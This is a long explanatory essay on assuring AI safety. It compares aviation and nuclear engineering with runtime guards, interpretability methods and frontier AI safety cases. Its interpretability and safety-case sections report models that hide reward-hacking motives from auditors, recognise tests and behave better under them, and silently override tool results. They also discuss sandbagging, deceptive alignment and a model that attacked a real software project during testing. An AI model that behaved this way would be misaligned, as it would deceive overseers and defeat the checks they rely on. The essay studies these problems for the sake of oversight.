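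HCAS also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similar grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion situations in each part, more than 20,000 times as many as each HCAS network handles. They present their results as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate of a certified product's size. The method also requires a complete set of right answers in advance, which few uses of AI have.

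### When the safeguard has to recognize what is around it

A geofence works because conventional instruments can measure a drone's position. A self-driving car, however, has to recognize pedestrians, road signs and other vehicles, which generally requires machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore separate perception, which builds a picture of the surroundings, from action, which decides what to do. Conventional software can check actions well. Given every vehicle's position and speed, it can calculate whether a lane change would cause a crash. But if the perception network has missed a pedestrian, the software will approve a path that hits that person.

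Perception can also fail after the sensors have detected something. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and kept switching until it settled on a bicycle 1.2 seconds before the crash. These changes kept it from correctly predicting her path. A guard that relied on the same software would have had no reliable prediction of her path to check the car's plans against.

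One solution is a guard with much simpler perception. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, suggest automatic emergency braking based on radar. Engineers could strongly assure it for a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But it might brake suddenly for something harmless and cause a collision from behind. It also would not address many other kinds of accidents. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at intersections.

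Engineers can reduce these problems with defense in depth, several layers of protection arranged so that no single failure causes an accident. A nuclear plant usually has three layers. The control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the limitation system fails. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

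Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to a car whose main AI detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency system would detect only an obstacle and brake hard at the last moment. They would add a second AI system between the two that avoids anything that might be dangerous, without identifying it. This system could change lanes well before the emergency system had to act. Nobody could strongly assure it, but it only has to make emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable.

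Designers can sometimes avoid the perception problem by changing the job. A driverless shuttle bus has to recognize pedestrians and cars if it shares the road with them, but it doesn't need sophisticated perception on an isolated track.

### Safeguards that fail together

The failure rates of two safeguards can be multiplied to find how often both fail together only if their failures are independent. If each safeguard fails once in 10,000 uses, independent failures would coincide once in 100 million uses. But suppose that one in 100 of the first safeguard's failures happens in fog so thick that the second also fails. The two will then fail together at least once in a million uses, which is 100 times as often.

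Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems with different designs are generally more reliable together than alone. But they object to assuming a specific gain in reliability, because developers cannot feasibly confirm that failures are as independent as a critical system requires. Testing for very rare joint failures has the same problem as testing for any very rare failure.

A guard simple enough to have no dangerous faults at all offers a firmer basis. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous error at most once in 10,000 uses, whether or not the guard is sound, and engineers are 99% sure that the guard has no faults. An accident requires both an AI error and a faulty guard, so its probability per use is at most:

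1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

This calculation doesn't assume that foggy days are as easy for the guard as clear ones, because a guard with no faults works on both. Engineers can't justify 99% confidence that a guard has no faults if the guard is itself a large neural network.

Learned guards also face a very large number of rare situations. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Koopman about two systems that each fail once in a million uses. One has 100 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million uses. The other has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, developers will have seen practically all of the first system's faults but only about 1% of the second's. If a self-driving car resembles the second system, many situations will remain that neither its main network nor its learned guard has encountered.

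Safeguards in chat models often share even more with the system they protect. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, so misreading a request can affect both the model's answer and whether it answers at all. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer external checks by a different kind of system, and they want developers to provide interfaces that let customers attach them. They expect even external checks to give only weak assurance if those checks use AI. For example, two language models trained on much the same text may well share some misunderstandings.

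### Assistants without a safe state

External checks work best when a model has a narrow job. If a hospital uses a model to summarize discharge letters, an ordinary program could compare the drugs and allergies in the patient's record with those in the summary, and reject any summary that left one out. The program would still accept a summary that listed every drug and allergy correctly but made a serious illness sound minor.

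Some outputs are easier to check than to produce. Bloomfield and Rushby describe using a language model to translate a description of a computer system into a formal language that a verification tool can analyze. If the tool finds a problem, it returns an error report and the model tries again. How the model arrived at the final version doesn't matter, as long as the tool is reliable. But a tool may be less reliable for unusual designs. For example, an aerodynamic simulator may give poor results for an airplane with different left and right sides.

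A general-purpose assistant has no equivalent of a flight envelope, because a guard often can't determine what an answer will be used for. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite a passage. The user could be improving an essay written in a second language or disguising plagiarism.

An assistant also lacks a safe state that works in every situation. A drone can land and a reactor can shut down, but a chat model that refuses to answer could harm someone who needs to know what to do about an overdose. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may leave them in worse condition than before it started. The company could create a safe state by keeping the old database until the move is complete, much as the shuttle operator made its problem easier by building a track. Someone has to create a safe state separately for each kind of task.

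Companies often treat human supervisors as the backup, but people can misjudge an emergency even with good information. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a British Midland Boeing 737 in 1989. After smoke entered the cabin, its pilots shut down the wrong engine, although several instruments showed which one was damaged. The damaged engine then failed completely, and 47 people died.

### Guaranteed safe AI

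The most ambitious version of this approach is guaranteed safe AI, which uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. The proposal would extend the kind of check used in a geofence to AI systems with much wider effects.

Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The world model would consist of equations for how insulin and food change a patient's blood sugar, with a range for what the patient might eat. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar to stay below one in a million per day. The verifier would have to show that this holds for every dose the system might choose. If the equations left out exercise, the patient could still collapse after a long run, even if the proof contained no errors.

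Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. They would accept a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm instead of absolute proof, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate with enough computation. They compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

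The proposal is still at the research stage. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, supports related work through its Safeguarded AI program. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas but notes that suitable world models "remain challenging to construct". It also describes a more limited method, which turns part of what a network has learned into ordinary code that engineers can verify. This would work better for skills that people can usually write as a program, such as steering a rocket, than for skills they can't explain step by step, such as recognizing a person they know.

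Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI speculative and object that it covers only three of the eight engineering steps, though they allow that the others, such as hazard analysis, may be implicit. The proposal's definition partly supports this reading. It sets requirements for the world model and also for the specification, which should reflect society's limits on risk, ideally set by collective deliberation. A team could hardly meet these conditions without analyzing hazards. But the definition includes no method for finding a hazard that nobody has thought of, such as the insulin patient's long run.

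*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the proponents' main published defense, answers other critics, chiefly Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who doubt that formal verification can achieve so much. It defends a specific use of formal methods, not every attempt to prove AI safe. It therefore leaves open who would do the missing steps and how.

Runtime monitoring is useful even with a safety guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model. A monitor on the insulin pump could detect that the patient's blood sugar was falling faster than the model's equations allowed, and switch to a cautious backup. A critic who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* overlooked this dependence when he or she called monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

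A harder objection to answer, from the same discussion, is that it's unclear how anyone could model human psychology cautiously enough to prove that an AI system won't exploit it. The makers of a chat assistant can't leave psychology out of their world model, as the makers of an insulin pump mostly can, because the assistant affects the world almost entirely through the people who read its answers.

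## How much of an AI model's inner workings can be understood

External safeguards work poorly for a general-purpose assistant, so its maker has a lot to gain from understanding the model itself. How much understanding is enough depends partly on what counts as understanding. Engineers approve aircraft without fully explaining every part, and some of what they rely on, such as predictions of how metal cracks, comes more from measurement than theory.

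### What counts as understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby say that the people who build and assess critical systems need "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) adopts the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that understanding something means having a grasp of it that one can use to explain, predict and act. A trainee pilot who can recite an airplane's stall speed but doesn't know that it rises in a steep turn has little understanding of stall speed in this sense.

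A person can understand something through an account that isn't true in every detail. Passengers can use a subway map to change trains even though it gets distances wrong and leaves out most of the city, but it would be a bad guide for deciding whether to walk. Elgin calls useful simplifications "felicitous falsehoods" and asks only that they be "true enough" for the purpose. Hazard analyses and risk models are simplifications too, so engineers have to know which decisions they are good enough for. Bloomfield adds that an account needs evidence connecting it to the world, since a false story can be coherent.

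Understanding a component can mean knowing what it does, knowing why it works, or being able to predict when it will fail. An airliner measures its speed with pitot tubes, small tubes that face into the oncoming air. Engineers know what a pitot tube does and why it works. The faster the airplane flies, the more the air pressure in the tube rises. Engineers can therefore predict that a tube blocked by ice will give false readings, as happened on Air France 447.

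The developers of a chat model know far more about what it does in their tests than about why it does it or when it will fail. People can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Meteorologists, for example, can explain why thunderstorms form but can't say where lightning will strike next. For safety, predicting failure matters most, and an explanation is valuable largely because it helps with prediction in conditions that nobody has tested.

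Bloomfield worries that companies will produce safety documents that nobody really understands, especially now that AI can write them. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Bloomfield proposes two documents to expose these gaps in understanding. An Understanding Basis is an argument that the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision. In a Personal Understanding Statement, someone involved in the decision explains what they understand, what evidence they base it on, and what doubts remain.

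For the hospital that wants a model to summarize discharge letters, the Understanding Basis might include how often summaries omitted an allergy in trials and why letters from two wards are reasonably representative of the rest. In a separate statement, the medical director might specify which omissions the checking program would catch. To test whether the director understood the argument, reviewers could insert a plausible but flawed step into it, or ask the director to defend the decision without AI tools.

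The proposal is preliminary, and Bloomfield has not yet run trials of it. It doesn't require anyone to explain the network, but if nobody knew what makes the model leave out an allergy, the director would have to say so in writing.

### Features and circuits

Interpretability research is the closest AI counterpart to inspecting an aircraft component, but researchers have to work out what the parts are because they have no engineering drawing to compare them with. They usually start with the network's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a piece of text. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input.

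Early researchers looked at one neuron at a time. Some neurons in image networks responded to recognizable things, such as wheels, but most neurons in language models seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers try to separate the concepts with a second network called a sparse autoencoder:

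1. They run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one layer.
2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each set of activations by adding together a few patterns from a large dictionary, which it learns during training. These patterns are called features.
3. They, or another AI model, read the passages in which a feature is strongest and give it a label.
4. They strengthen or weaken the feature and check whether the model's output changes as the label suggests.

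For a question about the capital of Texas, the result might look like this:

activations ≈ 4 × "Texas" + 2 × "capital city" + remainder

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes progress in dictionary learning, a method for identifying features, the patterns inside a model that represent concepts. When Anthropic researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers had found about 3% at most, and the dictionary failed to capture the rest.

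A list of features doesn't show how they interact. Circuit tracing estimates how much each feature affects later features and the final output. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". As of 2025, researchers had found only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

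Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used circuit tracing to investigate why the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). In one test, researchers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The trace showed that the model had already calculated an answer ending in 91 while reading the problem, and that this answer influenced the output more than the calculator's result did.

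This explains one answer quite well. It would take many more traces to learn in general when the model ignores a tool, including when the tool is right and the model is wrong.

### Translating activations into text

Features and circuits take trained researchers a long time to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore developed natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences. One copy of the model being studied, the verbalizer, receives a set of activations and writes a short description. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recreate the activations. The researchers train both copies to make the recreated activations match the originals, on the theory that a description must contain real information if the reconstructor can rebuild the activations from it.

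They score the match by the share of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activations)

Always guessing the mean would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. If the average squared distance from the mean is 10 and the average squared error is 3, the score is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A score of 0.7 concerns activations at a single layer, so it doesn't mean that the descriptions account for 70% of the model's behavior. The missing 30% may also include something important. The score doesn't directly reward truth or even readability, and in some early experiments the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. Training the verbalizer on readable summaries first largely prevented this.

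They also tested whether the descriptions correspond to something that affects the model's output. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", converted the edited text back into activations and used the difference to alter the model's processing. The model then ended the poem with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

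Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions make false statements about the text at a "substantial rate". A description may quote a sentence that isn't there or name the wrong king in a passage about Korean history. Descriptions are more reliable about the general theme than about specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighboring words. Researchers can check claims about the text against the original, but they can't use it to check a claim that the model suspects a trap.

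Even so, the method has found real faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer, as if the user's English were a translation. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Aviation engineers would recognize this as tracing a fault to its source, although the researchers started from the fault and not from a requirement.

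The method also helps detect when models recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions showed signs of Claude recognizing a test in 16% of runs of a destructive coding evaluation, although Claude never said so. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading these percentages literally, because they sampled 50 points in each response and counted the response if any description mentioned a test. In a scenario where the model had a chance to commit blackmail, this measure detected less test awareness than the model's written reasoning showed.

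### How often an audit finds a hidden motive

Anthropic used an auditing game to measure how useful the method is. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing this. An auditor then had to find the motive behind the odd behavior. In Anthropic's original version of the game, four teams investigated such a model and had access to a sample of its training data. In the 2026 version, the auditor was an AI agent, which had no access to the model's training data in the hardest setting.

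In that setting, the AI auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use natural language autoencoders, and in less than 3% with other tools. That is a large relative improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. Aviation engineers often rate a crack inspection method by the smallest crack it finds 90% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because the auditor had to diagnose the cause, not just notice that something was wrong.

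The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer contained information about the motive, and auditors of a new model may not know this. When they read a later layer instead, the descriptions mentioned individual quirks but not the idea that connected them.

Auditors also couldn't read everything. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens, or fragments of text, for each set of activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and an AI agent can easily produce more than that in one task. They also don't know whether every kind of information in a network can be put into words. For instance, a model may be unable to describe the trigger for a hidden backdoor even when other tools can detect it.

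### Whether networks are less tangled than they looked

Some researchers now think the field gave up on single neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known early evidence. One neuron in an image network responded to both cats and cars, which looked like an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share.

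Goodfire followed the essay with measurements of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron they examined does. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond strongly to a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The team also removed neurons and substituted values predicted from their descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired.

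The 95% figure comes from a fairly easy test, since most random passages have nothing to do with aTopic like Colorado. One neuron that responds to Colorado also has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Leaving the tornadoes out of its description would hardly change an average over many passages, but a safety assessor has to consider rare roles.

Other researchers are unconvinced by the broader argument. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Goodfire's results, because researchers may be able to identify a model's parts without knowing why it fails.

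### Finding faults and ruling them out

Amodei's essay is the best-known argument that AI companies need to understand their models. Amodei was writing about future systems with the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". His claim does not cover every model, although it is often taken to mean that releasing any model without understanding it is unacceptable. Avoiding total ignorance also requires much less than the near-complete understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby want.

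Amodei's goal is also closer to inspection than to traceability. He hopes for something like a brain scan that would be highly likely to reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive. A doctor can find a tumor on a scan without being able to explain the rest of the brain. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, although Amodei gave a range of five to ten years for a sophisticated and reliable scan. In 2025, he thought it was too early for governments to require such scans.

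Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, does not expect current lines of research to produce a highly reliable way of checking superintelligent systems, whether the research examines a model's internals or only its behavior (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, 2025). Nanda still wants companies to invest in interpretability as one of several layers of protection. In a passage quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little".

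An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence when audits usually miss what they are looking for. Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive. They run an audit that would find the motive 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden motive is:

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

With an audit that finds 90% of hidden motives, the same result would lower the chance to about 1.1%. Repeating the weaker audit would help only if the attempts did not share blind spots. The 90% figure would also have to be tested on models with known faults, and a fault that arose by itself might be harder to find than one that researchers had planted.

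The large interpretability teams have become more practical. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Google DeepMind team turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving specific safety problems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models working on long tasks in complex settings.

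Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had long aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks in full, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Examples include monitoring models for misaligned behavior that their written reasoning doesn't reveal, and finding the causes of incidents. Anthropic already builds monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

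Lindsey's reasons suggest that the need for such tools is growing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. Developers have relied on written reasoning because it is easy to read. As it becomes less informative, they have to depend more on tools that read activations, even if they are not ready.

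### Metal fatigue, turbulence and the missing margin

A reasonable objection is that this holds AI to a higher standard than aviation. Amodei calls the lack of understanding of AI essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, but a footnote to the same essay lists economies and snowflakes among the many things people understand in principle but not in detail. Aircraft engineers also know the equations for moving air but can't solve them exactly for the turbulence around a whole airplane, so they use approximations with constants fitted to experiments and check the results in wind tunnels and flight tests.

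Metal fatigue is an even better example. Repeated loads make small cracks grow, and engineers often estimate the growth with a formula called Paris's law:

crack growth per load cycle = *C* × (Δ*K*)ᵐ

Δ*K* describes how much the stress at the tip of the crack varies during each cycle. Engineers find *C* and *m* by testing samples of the metal, not by calculating them from the behavior of its atoms. If *m* is about 3, as it is for many aluminum alloys, a 10% increase in Δ*K* makes a crack grow about 33% faster.

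The formula is accurate enough to decide when to inspect a wing. Suppose a crack takes 20,000 flights to grow from the smallest size inspectors can reliably find to a dangerous one. An airline that inspects the wing at least every 10,000 flights will have at least two chances to find it. Airliner structures must also generally withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, which leaves room for error in the calculations. Engineers can use a formula they can't fully explain because they know the range in which it works and keep the aircraft well inside it.

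AI developers have empirical laws of their own. Scaling laws describe how a model's average error at predicting text falls as its maker uses more computing power, often in this form:

error = floor + *b* / (computing power)ᵏ

If *k* were 0.05, ten times as much computing power would reduce the part of the error above the floor by about 11%. Companies use such curves to plan expensive training runs. But the curves predict average error over an enormous amount of text, so two models with the same average could differ greatly in how often they deceive a user, just as two alloys of the same weight can differ in how quickly they crack.

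Regularities in a model's behavior would be more useful for safety if developers could count on them to last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in a set of Anthropic's tests. According to Nanda and colleagues, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8% when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test. The suppression was only partial, so the 8% doesn't measure how the model behaves in ordinary use, but it does show that the perfect test record was partly a result of the testing itself. Aluminum, by contrast, cracks the same way in a laboratory as on an airplane if the loads and surroundings are the same.

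Regularities can also weaken from one model to the next, as models' habit of writing out their reasoning has. An aircraft maker that changed its alloy would measure *C* and *m* again before relying on the formula. AI companies can repeat their tests on each new model, but they can't be sure that the tests still measure the same thing. Some interpretability tools also rely on concepts corresponding to directions in a network's activations, and Henry points out that this regularity might not hold for a much more capable model.

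For narrow tasks, developers and users can set something close to an engineering margin. The hospital could measure how often its model omits a drug or an allergy when summarizing letters of different lengths. If omissions stayed rare up to ten pages and then rose steadily, it could limit the model to letters of up to five pages and keep checking a sample of the summaries. It could do this without knowing why longer letters lead to more omissions. It would still need to watch for letters that were unusual in other ways, such as those written partly in another language.

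A developer worried about deliberate deception would struggle to set a similar safety margin. Page length can be measured, and errors become gradually more common as it increases. No one has identified a comparable quantity that predicts when a model will start to deceive, so the developer can't tell how far a model is from that point or set a limit halfway to it.

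## Moving the safety case from engineering to frontier AI

The developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and other people need a way to check the developer's reasons. In nuclear power and military aviation, engineers set out their reasons for considering a system safe in a safety case. Since 2024, researchers have been adapting this method to frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability.

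### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that an autopilot function is safe enough, and rests on evidence such as test results and design records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones that are easier to check. The context states where and how the system will operate, because a claim that is true of one airplane may not be true of another. Engineers also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case, and either answer each one or record it as a remaining doubt.

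A small case for the autopilot's altitude hold might claim that the function will not put the airplane into a dive from which the crew can't recover. The context might be one type of airliner, flown by two trained pilots, at least 1,000 feet above the ground. The engineers could then argue for four smaller claims:

1. The hazard analysis found every credible way in which altitude hold could push the nose down.
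2. If altitude hold does push the nose down, a separate monitor disconnects it within a second.
3. No single fault can disable both altitude hold and the monitor.
4. After the monitor disconnects altitude hold, the pilots have enough height and control to recover.

Engineers could support the claim about the monitor's speed by introducing faults and timing its response. They could test the pilots' recovery in a simulator, and examine the wiring, power supplies and sensors for shared faults. It is harder to find evidence that the hazard analysis is complete, since nobody can test for a hazard that no one has thought of. The engineers would have to rely on the method they used, the people who took part and the accident records of similar airplanes.

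Suppose a reviewer notices that altitude hold and the monitor read the same sensor. This contradicts the claim about single faults, so the engineers have to change the design. Another reviewer might notice that the pilots in the simulator knew a failure was coming. The test results then no longer support the claim based on them, though surprised pilots might still avoid a crash. Philosophers call a doubt that contradicts a claim a rebutting defeater, and one that breaks the link between a claim and its evidence an undercutting defeater. Undercutting defeaters are easier to overlook because the results still look good.

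Engineers often draw a whole safety case as a diagram. In one widely used format, Goal Structuring Notation, arrows lead from the main claim down through smaller claims to the evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this format.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues applied the method to frontier AI in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). They focused on catastrophes, which they defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and sorted the possible arguments for safety into four kinds.

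In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it or its users tried. In a control argument, the developer relies on safeguards around the model to prevent one. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause a catastrophe but claims that it won't, because it behaves as intended. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgment of an AI adviser that has proved credible. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to need the other three arguments as models became too capable for inability arguments.

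Aviation has rough counterparts to most of these arguments. A cabin reading light can't bring down an airliner, a monitor limits what an autopilot can do, and engineers have reason to trust a flight computer after years of careful development. But aviation has no counterpart to the deference argument, which relies on an AI adviser's judgment that a system is safe, because nobody approves an autopilot on the advice of another autopilot. A developer using this argument would first need a safety case for the adviser.

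Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out how a company might use such a case. The developer writes it, someone else reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator uses it to make a decision. All of them should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

A safety case differs from a safety framework, which is a company's policy for managing risks from all its models. Most frameworks name dangerous abilities and specify what the company will do if a model acquires them. A company could show that it had followed its framework perfectly and still not have a safety case, because the framework might set the thresholds for those abilities in the wrong place. A safety case also has to explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to release.

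The UK AI Security Institute started a research program on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers and their collaborators have since written sketches and templates for several kinds of argument, including one for safeguards against misuse and one in which AI systems debate each other to help people judge their answers.

### A case about cyberattacks

One of these templates, by Goemans and colleagues (2024), is for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The developer first describes how someone could use the model to cause serious harm, then chooses test tasks that represent the difficult parts of such an attack. If the model fails them under favorable conditions, the developer argues that it would not help much in a real attack.

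For example, a company might claim that its model can't give an amateur serious help in shutting down a power company's computers. The context includes who can use the model and what tools it has. The company's security experts decide that the amateur would have to find a way into the network, move from the office computers to the control systems, and avoid detection. They build a practice network and let the model try each step with good tools and plenty of time. The model fails, and the company offers the results as evidence.

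The case has several possible defeaters. The experts may have overlooked an easier attack, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. The testers may have given the model poor instructions, so a skilled user could get more out of it. The model may also have performed badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A company would need different evidence to answer each doubt.

The number of test attempts also matters. If the model fails in all of 40 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 7%, by the same 95% bound as in the earlier chat model example. An attacker who tried 50 times at that rate would have more than a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule this out, a company needs either many more test attempts or evidence that the model is far from succeeding.

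The results also go out of date. After release, users find better ways to prompt a model and build new tools for it, so a model that fails a task in March may succeed at it in October. To account for this, Buhl and colleagues include a safety margin in their sketch of a safety case, which allows for a year of expected improvement in tools and prompting, and for further training. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer has to write a new case. Airlines similarly set inspection dates for a growing crack, although forecasts of how fast people will improve a model are much less reliable than measurements of metal.

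By 2026, some models were too capable for this kind of argument. One of them attacked a real software project during the UK AI Security Institute's test described earlier. The developer of such a model needs a safety case based on safeguards instead. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes how hired testers could measure the effort needed to get around the safeguards, and how the developer could then estimate how many attackers that effort would deter. This estimate depends on how determined attackers are, which is harder to test than whether a model can break into a practice network.

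### Decisions made during development

All these examples concern the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that this departs from the method the AI researchers meant to borrow. In the AI cases, a developer argues that its model is safe because it found no serious fault at the end of development. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aerospace safety case draws on engineering decisions made throughout development.

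Suppose a company discovers in its final tests that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the company begins its safety case at that point, it can only restrict a model that already has the ability. If it had begun earlier, it could have considered removing the relevant research from the training data. It could also have rejected a design that performed better but reasoned in a form people couldn't read. Feakins and colleagues propose that the safety case cover such decisions, then follow the system through release and use until the company retires it.

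Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal by Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute to write separate safety cases for parts of development, such as a "pretraining safety case". They think this would hide how one stage affects another. They also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest that the opposite may be true, since people working with a powerful and opaque system have more need of an organization that notices problems and acts on them.

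Some of their criticisms are about technique. In the cyberattack template, they found a claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" supported directly by evidence, with no argument for why that evidence was enough. They also criticize Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that developers could turn safety arguments into hard standards, because safety cases exist partly to avoid fixed rules that don't fit the system.

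Deciding what counts as a hazard is a more serious problem. For example, developers must decide whether a model pursuing a badly specified goal is already a hazard, or becomes one only when it could kill thousands of people. Aircraft engineers can base their safety requirements on established regulations, but AI developers have no comparable starting point.

Feakins and colleagues give their own example of a safety case, whose main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that claim are two hazardous events. In the first, the model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, it only pretends to share its developers' goals (deceptive alignment). For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at release and afterward, with evidence for each.

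They work through the weapons hazard in more detail. The developers can't remove all the dangerous information from the training data because there is too much text to check, so they train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Since that method is imperfect, they add deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and a named person has to decide whether to accept it. That person also has to consider side effects, such as the tendency of models trained on human feedback to flatter users.

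This is a better record of the developers' reasoning than a set of test scores. However, the evidence in the diagram comes from general research, and a paper showing that a technique worked on one company's model doesn't show that it worked on another's. A real case would need results from the model in question.

Some of the published results are also doubtful. Feakins and colleagues cite the fall in covert actions among OpenAI's models as an example of risk reduction, but, as mentioned earlier, part of that fall may have come from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

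An aerospace engineer can calculate how much a thicker spar will strengthen a wing before anyone builds it, but an AI developer who removes a million documents from the training data has to test the model to find out how much less dangerous it is. This difference weakens the comparison with aerospace. Decisions made during AI development belong in the safety case, but much of their value as evidence depends on the same final tests that Feakins and colleagues consider insufficient.

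The papers that Feakins and colleagues criticize partly address the criticism. Buhl and colleagues used release as their main example but wrote that a safety case could also inform a decision to start training. They noted that in some industries developers begin the case before building the system and keep updating it. Clymer and colleagues said their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge these passages but find them too brief, and the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

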